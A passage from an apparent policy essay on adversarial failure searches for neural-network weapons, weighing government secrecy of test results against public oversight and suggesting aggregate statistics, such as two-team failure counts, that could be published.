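Much of the public evidence about failure searches comes from cars and civil aircraft. For adversarial testing tools, even the Department of Defense guidebook refers readers to a 2018 paper by Tuncali and others on self-driving vehicles.

The guidebook describes one case in which a team of experts prepared for flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. They worked through how the network's commands, or the handover between the software and a person, could become dangerous. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. This shows that looking for failures can find problems that the usual checks missed. However, the team relied on structured human reasoning and studied flight control, so the case doesn't show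 how well an automated search would work on target recognition.

Governments have good reason to keep the results of failure searches secret. As with a car's detector, publishing a failure of a weapon's detector helps engineers repair it, but an enemy can also exploit the failure. In its memorandum, the White House allows for this by asking for test methods at "appropriate classification levels".

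Secrecy also prevents outsiders from doing the checks that make such evidence worth having. They can't recalculate a failure probability with a different share of decoys, or judge whether the limits on a worst-case search were too narrow. If officials release only favourable results, a weapon that passed one search and failed four could look the same as one that passed all five. The public may not even know the intended conditions of use. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, although it is not classified. The revised doctrine describes a possible future need for completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

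An independent office with access to secret results can do some of this checking for the public. GAO auditors asked whether the Pentagon's test office needs an explicit requirement to oversee classified programs and more secure workspace to do so.

Officials could also publish some facts about a search without describing any failure, such as how many runs it used, which kinds of disturbance it varied, how many failures it found, and how many of those the engineers repaired. Two teams with security clearance could search the same weapon separately and publish only how many failures each team found and how many both found. Outsiders could then estimate how many failures both teams had missed, as in the earlier two-team example, though the estimate would probably be too low here as well.
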